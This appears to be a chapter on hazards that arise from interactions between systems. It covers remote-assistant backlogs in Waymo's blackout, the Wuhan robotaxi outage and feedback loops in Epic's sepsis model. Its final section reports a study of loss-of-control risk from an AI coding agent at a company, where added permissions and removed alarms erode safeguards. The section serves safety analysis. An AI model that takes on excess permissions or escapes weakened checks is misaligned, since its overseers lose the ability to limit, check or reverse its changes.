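An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly a pool of remote assistants can fail. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout area and each meets a dark signal every three minutes. Together, they meet about 267 dark signals a minute (800 / 3). Ten assistants who each need one minute per request can answer ten requests a minute.

If the cars refer 2% of encounters to remote assistants, about five requests arrive each minute and the assistants are busy roughly half the time. At 5%, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog at first grows by about three a minute.

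The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car meets no new signals and so sends no new requests. If M cars are still moving and they refer a share p of their encounters, they send p × M / 3 requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when this equals the ten requests a minute that the assistants can clear. With p = 5%, that happens when M is 600, which leaves 200 cars standing still, each for about 20 minutes.

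| Share of encounters referred | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped once the backlog levels off | Time until a car gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3 | 5 | 1 minute |
| 3% | 8.0 | 8 | Slightly over 1 minute |
| 4% | 10.7 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 13.3 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 26.7 | 500 | 50 minutes |

The service works at 3% but breaks down at 5%, even though each car is only slightly more cautious. The queue stabilises by itself only because a quarter of the fleet is blocking intersections.

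Slower answers can also cause a lasting backlog. If the cars still refer only 2% but an assistant needs two minutes to judge an intersection full of confused drivers, the team can answer only five requests a minute, fewer than arrive. Fleet size has a similar threshold. With 500 cars, a 5% referral rate and one-minute answers, about eight requests arrive each minute and no lasting backlog forms. A company could operate 500 cars through several blackouts without trouble, then have 800 cars in the next one and receive requests faster than its team can answer them.

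The example is invented and doesn't estimate Waymo's staffing. Waymo's cars crossed about eight dark signals each on average over the whole day, far fewer than the cars in the example, and Waymo has not published how many assistants were on duty or how many requests they received. The backlog explanation comes from Waymo.

Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written in the first days after the blackout. The cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received. Smith also suspected that companies manage their queues of requests badly, which could make delays far worse than the shortage of assistants alone would. Photographs from the evening of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot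 move until they have freed the one in front of it.

### Analysing a system of systems

An analyst who models only one car and one assistant will find that a late answer leaves the car stopped in the road, but will miss the cause of the delay, which is the other 799 cars. A "system of systems" is a set of independent systems that together do something none of them can do alone. A taxi fleet with its assistants and depots is one example. Another is the wider arrangement that includes traffic signals, police and ambulances, although nobody is in charge of it. A review for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission describes eight infrastructure failures that arose at least partly from interactions between systems, and argues that the usual methods deal poorly with such interactions.

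SafeSoS is a hazard analysis process for such cases. *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat) develops it for a quarry where driverless trucks carry rock between two crushers. Analysts describe the system at three levels. The macro level covers the whole site, including weather, visitors and vehicles that might stray onto it. The meso level covers the messages and commands that pass between machines and people, and the micro level covers the states of a single machine. At each level, the analysts record the structure and behaviour, then apply guide words as in HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry.

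The guide word "more" has an unusual meaning here. In a chemical plant it might mean too much flow through a valve. In SafeSoS it can also mean that more machines are operating than the designers intended. A version of the analysis for Waymo's fleet could include these entries:

| Level | Guide word | Question | Answer on 20 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | More | What if far more cars meet dark signals at once than in earlier outages? | Requests exceed what the assistants can answer |
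| Meso | Late | What if a confirmation takes 20 minutes? | The car waits at the intersection |
| Meso | No | What if nobody answers the first responders' hotline? | Firefighters cannot get a car moved |
| Micro | No | What does a car do if no answer ever comes? | It stays where it is until someone intervenes |

An earlier incident should have made the question about the hotline easy to ask. On 8 June 2025, more than six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

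In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat analyze in detail the procedure by which an operator takes a truck out of the automated fleet to drive it by remote control. They draw all the messages in the order the machines send them, and a small program turns the drawing into a table with a row for each machine and each message. They then ask how each machine could fail and how each message could be lost, late or wrong. They find that the fleet's control system could release a truck before the remote control had connected to it. In the worst case, nobody could then stop the truck in an emergency.

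This useful result came from the order of the messages. But the quarry operated at most eight trucks, and the drawing shows one handover at a time. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that their tables make it hard to find a failure that spreads through a chain of machines. Their 2022 article, *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)*, adds fault trees and other methods to the process. For the blackout, SafeSoS would probably have led an analyst to ask what happens with more cars, but the analyst would have had to calculate how many are too many.

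### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram helps analyze hazards in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. The analyst writes down quantities that can rise or fall and joins them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A closed loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing and amplifies a change. A loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change.

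The blackout produces several loops around the number of stopped cars:

- *Fewer cars asking (balancing).* More stopped cars leave fewer moving ones (minus), so fewer requests arrive and fewer cars stop. This loop held the backlog at 200 in the example.
- *Congestion (reinforcing).* More stopped cars cause more congestion. Crowded intersections are harder to judge, so the cars refer more of them, and more cars stop.
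- *Robotaxis behind robotaxis (reinforcing).* More stopped cars trap more cars behind them. Fewer answers then free a car at once (minus), which leaves more cars stopped (minus).
- *Calls for help (reinforcing).* More stopped cars lead to more calls from dispatchers. If the same staff handle the calls and the cars, less time remains for the cars (minus), and more cars stay stopped (minus).

Waymo has not published data showing how strong any of these loops was. The loop through the hotline is plausible because company representatives said at the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The surge therefore slowed both of the ways Waymo had provided to clear a stuck car, remote assistance and the hotline.

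A company can add a balancing loop by taking cars off the road as the backlog grows. The delay in that loop is critical, and in this case about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. A recall can also make things worse for a while, because cars on their way to a depot have to cross more dark signals. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which avoids much of this problem if the cars can find somewhere to park.

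The signs on the arrows show the direction of each effect but not its size, so the diagram cannot show whether congestion or the falling number of moving cars will have the stronger effect. In system dynamics, the field that uses these diagrams, modellers turn them into equations to work this out. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, combined system dynamics with hazard modelling to assess the safety of unmanned aircraft.

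### Simulating the fleet

The queue example is already a crude fleet simulation. In the 5% case, about 35 cars are stopped ten minutes after the surge begins, and about 120 are stopped after 55 minutes. A company that reacts within ten minutes therefore has far fewer cars to clear than one that takes as long as Waymo did.

A proper simulation puts the cars on a street map, so that a stopped car blocks whatever is behind it. It takes request rates and answer times from the company's logs and gives each assistant only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Engineers then turn off the traffic signals in part of the simulated city and record how many cars stop, for how long, and how much later an ambulance arrives. A search program like the one described earlier for braking conflicts could vary the time of day, the size of the outage and the number of assistants to find the worst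 combinations.

This simulation needs a realistic model of how cars and people behave when the streets are jammed, but it doesn't need realistic images, unlike a simulation of one car's sensors. The model is difficult to build because the ordinary logs contain little of this behavior. Engineers should first check that the simulation reproduces what happened on 20 December. Outsiders can't do this check because Waymo hasn't released the durations or locations of the stops.

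### Wuhan: one failure and at least a hundred cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Some stood in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). Passengers were stuck for hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

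The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" but did not identify the part that had failed, and said on 1 April that they were still investigating. The Chinese authorities responded more broadly than California's did after the blackout. According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, they stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, which also affected companies whose cars had kept running.

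If the police were right, Wuhan was a shared-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units that depend on the same thing. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given evening, so that an average of 0.1 cars stop per evening. If the cars fail independently, two or more will stop on the same evening less than once in 200 evenings, and all 100 will practically never do so. Now suppose the cars themselves never fail but all need one server, which fails on one evening in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at the average cannot distinguish this fleet from the first, because the average is still 0.1 cars per evening, but every server failure stops all 100 cars.

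The San Francisco stoppages also had a shared cause, since one blackout affected all the cars. But most cars could still drive, and how many stopped depended on how many others were requesting help. A server failure stops the same share of a fleet whether it has 50 cars or 500. A queue for remote assistants may cause no trouble with 500 cars but block the city with 800. A small trial can therefore reveal a dependence on one server more easily than an overloaded pool of assistants.

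Traditional methods are well suited to failures like the one in Wuhan. An analyst lists everything the cars share, such as servers, mobile networks, maps and software releases, and asks what the cars would do if any one of these failed. The cars should be designed so that no such failure makes them all stop in the middle of the road.

### Waymo's remedies

Waymo told the commission that it had already made two technical changes. An internal system now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which makes the cars there ask for confirmation less often.

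Both changes address the mechanism. In the queue example, reducing the referral rate from 5% to 2% removes the backlog, and the early alert shortens the delay before the company acts. Marking a region is probably the more valuable of the two because it prevents the backlog from forming. However, the confirmations existed because the software was sometimes uncertain, and that uncertainty remains when cars stop requesting them. During a blackout, police officers may be directing traffic by hand. Rivers reported that one of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped in that situation. No published evidence connects the recall with the blackout setting, but a company that reduces confirmations should first test how its cars respond to police directing traffic without them. Marking a region by mistake would also change the behaviour of every car in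 it, which makes a mistaken mark a new shared cause.

The filing also describes a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call. At the March hearing, Waymo also cited better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These steps are sensible, but their effect is hard to judge because the company would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per mile as its software improves. If it reduces staff in line with average demand, fewer people will be available in the next emergency.

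Waymo could also limit how long a car waits for a remote assistant, a remedy the company did not list. Its cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection to the assistants. By the company's account, the problem on 20 December was slow answers, and a car with a good connection can wait a long time for an answer. A car could treat a minute without an answer like a lost connection and leave the intersection if there is room. Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as fully capable of driving without human help.

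### Plans that grow with the fleet

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. The city disagrees, and SFMTA wants the state to require every company with driverless cars to have an emergency plan scaled to its fleet size and service area. Companies would have to consult and practise with local agencies, share data on stops, and revise their plans when they add cars or territory. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman goes further and argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

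The city's argument is the stronger one, even though the city has an interest in getting company data and more influence over permits, which the state controls. The hazard depends on the number of cars, so a plan that was adequate for 300 may be useless for 800. Waymo's experience with smaller outages shows how easily success at one scale can mislead. An earthquake could also disable the mobile network, in which case adding remote assistants would not help.

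Fleet size alone is a poor measure, however. A thousand cars spread over five cities are less likely to overwhelm their assistants in one blackout than a thousand cars in San Francisco. The plan should depend on how many cars a single event can stop at once and how many people would be free to help them. The exercises would also have to test the real queue under load, because managers and fire chiefs who only talk through a scenario will not discover that a dispatcher could spend 53 minutes on the phone. Waymo could send its assistants simulated requests from hundreds of cars while city dispatchers call the hotline, and measure how long the cars and the dispatchers wait.

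To set a pass mark for such a test, regulators would need to know how often cars request help on an ordinary day and how much spare capacity the assistants have. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

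## Sepsis prediction in hospitals: a model that reads its users' actions

A hospital prediction model can change its own future input, because the staff who see its alerts also write the records it uses. Sepsis prediction is a well-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are vague, so many hospitals use software to detect it earlier.

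In 2018, Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used programs for predicting sepsis. Epic's medical record software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version of the model combined weighted entries from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more alerted the staff. A clinician might then order a blood culture (a test for bacteria), a lactate test (a sign of strained organs), antibiotics or intravenous fluids. These orders went into the record, and antibiotics were one of the model's inputs.

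### Accuracy before and after clinicians acted

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 adult hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers took the first order for any of the four tests and treatments as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis, and compared the model's accuracy before and after that moment.

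Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 8 and 3, and three without it scored 1, 2 and 4. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

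Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted until | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| A clinician first ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients. The strong result in the first row has no practical value because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis.

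Part of the fall comes from having to predict earlier, with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when a clinician first acted, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from that of relying on clinicians' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. By this rough comparison, earlier timing explains more than half of the fall, and dependence on clinicians' actions explains the rest.

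The result also depended on how quickly Michigan's clinicians worked. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The same model might have been more useful in a hospital with slower staff.

### How suspicion raises the score

The first feedback loop works as follows:

1. A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
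2. The orders enter the patient's record.
3. At the next update, the score rises above the threshold and an alert appears.
4. The staff take the alert as independent evidence of sepsis and order more tests and treatments.
5. The new entries raise the score again.

In a causal loop diagram, this would be a reinforcing loop. The Michigan results support the first three steps. Kamran and colleagues did not measure whether alerts led to more orders, so the last two steps are plausible but unproven at Michigan.

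This loop can make a mistaken suspicion look confirmed. The opposite case is probably more dangerous. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders tests, and the score stays low for the patient who most needs the alert. This can happen even when the software calculates the score correctly and the staff record every order accurately.

The definition of sepsis can also depend on what clinicians do. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) points out that the current criteria for children require a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor has ordered a microbiological test. Sepsis-3, which researchers often use for adults, is based on a culture and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction. An alert that leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can therefore make its own prediction more likely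 to be counted as correct.

Staff behaviour can be a useful input. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes an early warning system that deliberately uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, since nurses watch a patient more closely when they are worried. A doctor can learn something new from an alert based on a nurse's worry, but the nurse would not.

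### Different hospitals and a new version

The first version also performed differently from hospital to hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to say which factor mattered most. A hospital needs to know which patients a model suits, just as the operator of a driverless car needs to know its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in.

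Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the range fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. The old version, running unseen, had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 up to the onset of sepsis.

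The improvement is large, but all four systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from the local training. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the new model's scores at that stage.

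By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The Michigan findings therefore describe an outdated model that was still in use.

### How successful treatment misleads the next model

Another feedback loop appears when a hospital retrains its model. Suppose 100 patients arrive each year with a dangerous combination of low blood pressure and high lactate. Without early treatment, 40 of them deteriorate, and early treatment cuts this to 10. The hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records, and the model raises an alert when the predicted risk is at least 20%. Staff treat these patients early only if the model raises an alert.

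| Year | Risk the model learned from the year before | Alert? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 40 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 10 |

In year 3 the model rates a dangerous pattern as fairly safe because the staff dealt with it so well in year 2. The records are accurate, but they show the risk with early treatment, and the hospital needs to know the risk without it.

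Training on all past years only delays the problem. The learned risk is then 40% for year 2, 25% for year 3, 20% for year 4 and 17.5% for year 5, when the alerts stop. Real doctors would not ignore such obvious signs just because there was no alert, so the effect should be weaker in practice. It is likely to be strongest for subtle patterns that staff would miss without the model.

Developers in Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions. When they were creating version 4, family doctors could already see version 3's scores and might act on them, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

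### Simulating the loop in intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effect with records from about 130,000 intensive care patients in two hospital systems. The models predicted death and acute kidney injury, not sepsis. For the retraining experiment, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and applied it to the next. When the model correctly predicted a death, they changed the outcome to survival with a fixed probability, as if the prediction had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

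After each retraining, the alert threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths. In one dataset, preventing just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths lowered the model's specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.60 if nobody used the model, 0.48 if its use prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 0.41 if it prevented 50%. Specificity therefore fell more between 0% and 5% than between 5% and 50%. One possible reason is that Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated as safe. These patients look healthy in the records, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must raise many more alarms to include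 them.

The researchers simulated two other situations. In one, using a kidney injury model prevented some deaths before anyone trained a model to predict death. In the other, both models ran at once, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other outdated. I.M. Matters (2023) gives the ranges from the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

| Situation | Loss |
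|---|---|
| Retraining a death model once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Training a death model after a kidney injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Running both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The upper figure in the last row comes from a simulation in which staff acted on 75% of predictions. Its measure is strict, because it counts every out-of-date prediction as useless, even one that would still have been right. At low rates of use, the two models barely affected each other.

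Vaid and colleagues tried telling the model which patients' care had changed because of a prediction, and they tried removing those patients from the training data. Each remedy only partly restored the model's performance. In the example above, removing those patients would leave no year 2 patients with the dangerous pattern. Both remedies require a hospital to record which predictions its staff acted on, and the researchers urge hospitals to start immediately.

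### Finding the loops

An analyst can start by mapping how staff use the model. The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) framework has five elements: people, tasks, tools, organisation and physical environment. *Human-Centered Sepsis Management in Clinical Work Systems* (Rahmadani, Simsekler and Anwar, 2026) applies them to sepsis care. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to use SEIPS at Stanford to study the work around a prediction model and identify the "emergent properties" that affect its results. FRAM, the subject of the next section, is another way to map linked activities.

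For loops through the record, the map should include the reason for each entry that the model uses.

| Entry | Why it is in the record | Depends on suspicion? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Staff register every patient | No |
| Temperature at a scheduled check | The ward checks every patient | No |
| Extra temperature check at night | A nurse is worried | Yes |
| Blood culture order | A doctor suspects infection | Yes |
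| Antibiotic order | A doctor has decided to treat | Yes |

A map shows where a loop could exist but not how strong it is. Analysts can measure its strength by comparing the model's accuracy before and after each human action, as Kamran and colleagues did. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.61 for scores from before an order for fluids but only 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture, so the blood culture was the more informative sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

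Hospitals can also run a model silently before launch, calculating scores that nobody sees. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model this way on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition and did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy was not significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result is an exception that deserves more attention.

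When the model runs silently, staff don't see its alerts, so the alerts can't affect whether patients in the records develop sepsis. Doctors' orders still affect the scores, so Dutta and colleagues also needed the before-and-after comparison. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to alerts, or what will happen when the hospital retrains the model on patients whom the alerts have helped.

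Simulated deployment can address those questions, and it can model limits on staff time as well as retraining. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* follows simulated surgical patients from operation to discharge and each day selects those at highest risk for extra care, up to the number staff can handle. This allows a fair comparison between a slightly less accurate model that predicts earlier and a more accurate one that predicts on the day of discharge. Such studies are rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies of AI decision support in emergency care and found one that used simulation before launch and two that evaluated a tool after deployment.

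Monitoring after launch is still necessary, because conditions can change even if the model does not. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts because their pattern had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their models and thresholds stayed fixed, and attributed changes in the systems' behaviour to the conditions of use.

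The second loop also distorts monitoring. In year 2 of the example, the model alerts staff to 100 patients and only 10 deteriorate, so 90 alerts look false, even though 30 of them led staff to prevent deterioration. To distinguish these 30 from the false alerts, a hospital needs to know what staff did after each alert, and even then it can only estimate what would have happened if they had not acted.

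### False alarms and attention

Alert fatigue occurs when staff stop paying attention to alerts after too many false ones. In Scientific American, the emergency physician Karin Molander describes colleagues "turning off that alert without even acknowledging it". Alert fatigue is an interaction hazard because its effect depends on both the software's error rate and how staff respond to it.

Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis in a month. With a high threshold, the model issues 240 alerts, which flag 60 of these patients. Staff look into 80% of the alerts, so they reach 48 of the patients. The hospital then lowers the threshold to catch more cases. The model now flags 80 of the patients but issues 800 alerts, and the overworked staff look into only 45% of them, so they reach 36 patients. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how making a model more sensitive can lead a hospital to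 catch fewer cases.

The new version of Epic's model still has this problem. In Wong and colleagues' study, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% might be a good balance. At Mass General Brigham, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

The measured burden of false alerts also depends on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently, without local training, for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each patient once, using the highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours,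 which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. By that count, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce alert fatigue. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an earlier false alarm, and the muting that followed hid the alert that mattered. Muting can therefore create a new hazard, so a hospital should include its muting rule in the silent trial.

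### Tools that were followed by fewer deaths

Patients did better in several studies of sepsis prediction. The best-known system is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a multi-site study of more than 590,000 encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of the alerts, compared with 6% to 45% for most systems, so alert fatigue is not inevitable.

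The mortality result is weaker evidence, because the study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or when the ward has enough nurses, and either can affect survival. A Korean trial of a cardiac arrest model, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. It found fewer arrests and deaths among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, but the staff's response determined each patient's group.

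Before-and-after studies avoid that problem but have others. The same systematic review reports a 17% relative fall in deaths, adjusted for patient mix, season and longer-term trends, after one hospital system introduced a deep learning sepsis model. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study of Epic's original model that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. They distrust this result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Alerts that make staff more aware of sepsis may lead them to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment did not improve.

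In July 2026, researchers at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers published results for the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts worsening from any cause, not just sepsis. The system sent alerts to rapid response teams, who come to the bedside of patients in danger. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The raw figures imply 24% lower odds of death, and adjusting for risk reduced this to 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from differences between the patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) notes that the teams also went out more often. The alerts may therefore have helped by prompting a specific action from people whose job was to respond.

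Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, would provide stronger evidence. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a handful, including one of CONCERN, and notes that many AI early warning systems have not reduced mortality. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

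A trial published in June 2026 tested a different use of AI, in which language models check almost immediately whether sepsis care has met a federal quality standard. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) describe the system in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% among physicians who received this feedback and 70.1% among the others, with no significant difference in intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The trial included only 301 patients, so it could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

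## An AI coding agent inside a company: how ordinary variation adds up

A hospital that mutes repeated alerts makes a small, sensible adjustment to a heavy workload. Software companies make many such adjustments when their staff use AI coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read, write and run code with little supervision. Someone gives an agent an extra permission so it can finish a task, or removes an alarm that has never detected a problem. Each change is easy to defend, but together they can leave a company with much weaker safeguards than its managers think it has.

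Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such hazards at a company that develops advanced AI and whose staff use an agent to write code. They applied three methods: STPA, the method used earlier on the Tempe crash; FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine; and STECA, which checks a written plan for gaps. Their main concern was loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

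### A company assembled from public documents

The company is hypothetical. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from safety frameworks, risk reports and other material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also drew on research on controlling AI agents and on laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

The researchers assumed that the company already limits what the agent can access, monitors its work, has people review its code, runs at least some agents in restricted environments, and lets staff report problems. Some of these assumptions come directly from the documents, and the researchers added the others. They do not claim that any real developer has exactly these safeguards or has experienced the hazards they describe.

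They also kept the model coarse. Code review at a large company involves many tests, rules and people, but the FRAM model treats it as one activity. This keeps the model small enough to follow, although a hazard that arises inside the review process will not appear in it. They did not estimate probabilities, because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened and there is no established way to break one down into steps that analysts could assign probabilities to.

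### Work as imagined and work as done

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). His book of the same name (Hollnagel, 2018) distinguishes work as imagined, which is how managers and procedures describe a job, from work as done. The two differ because no procedure covers every situation. People run short of time, tools or information, so they adjust, and their adjustments are approximate but usually good enough.

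Hollnagel concludes that success and failure have the same source, because the adjustments that get the work done on most days will occasionally combine badly. An analyst using FRAM therefore starts by modelling how an activity normally goes well. The method has four steps: describe the functions, describe how each one varies, look for ways the variations could combine, and decide how to monitor and manage them.

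A function is an activity that produces a result, such as "to pour boiling water". A person, an organisation or a machine can carry it out. Analysts describe a function by up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: to integrate a code change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A developer submits the change |
| Output | The result | The change is part of the company's code |
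| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The automated tests are working |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A reviewer's time |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The review rules |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and order | The release schedule |

A coupling exists when the output of one function is also an input, precondition, resource, control or time aspect of another. Hollnagel illustrates this with instant noodles. Opening the lid meets the precondition for pouring in the water. Pouring produces noodles covered with boiling water, which is the input that starts the wait. Reading the instructions provides the time aspect, a wait of two to three minutes. An analyst who records only inputs and outputs gets an ordinary flow chart, which leaves out influences captured by the other aspects, such as a review rule written a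 year ago.

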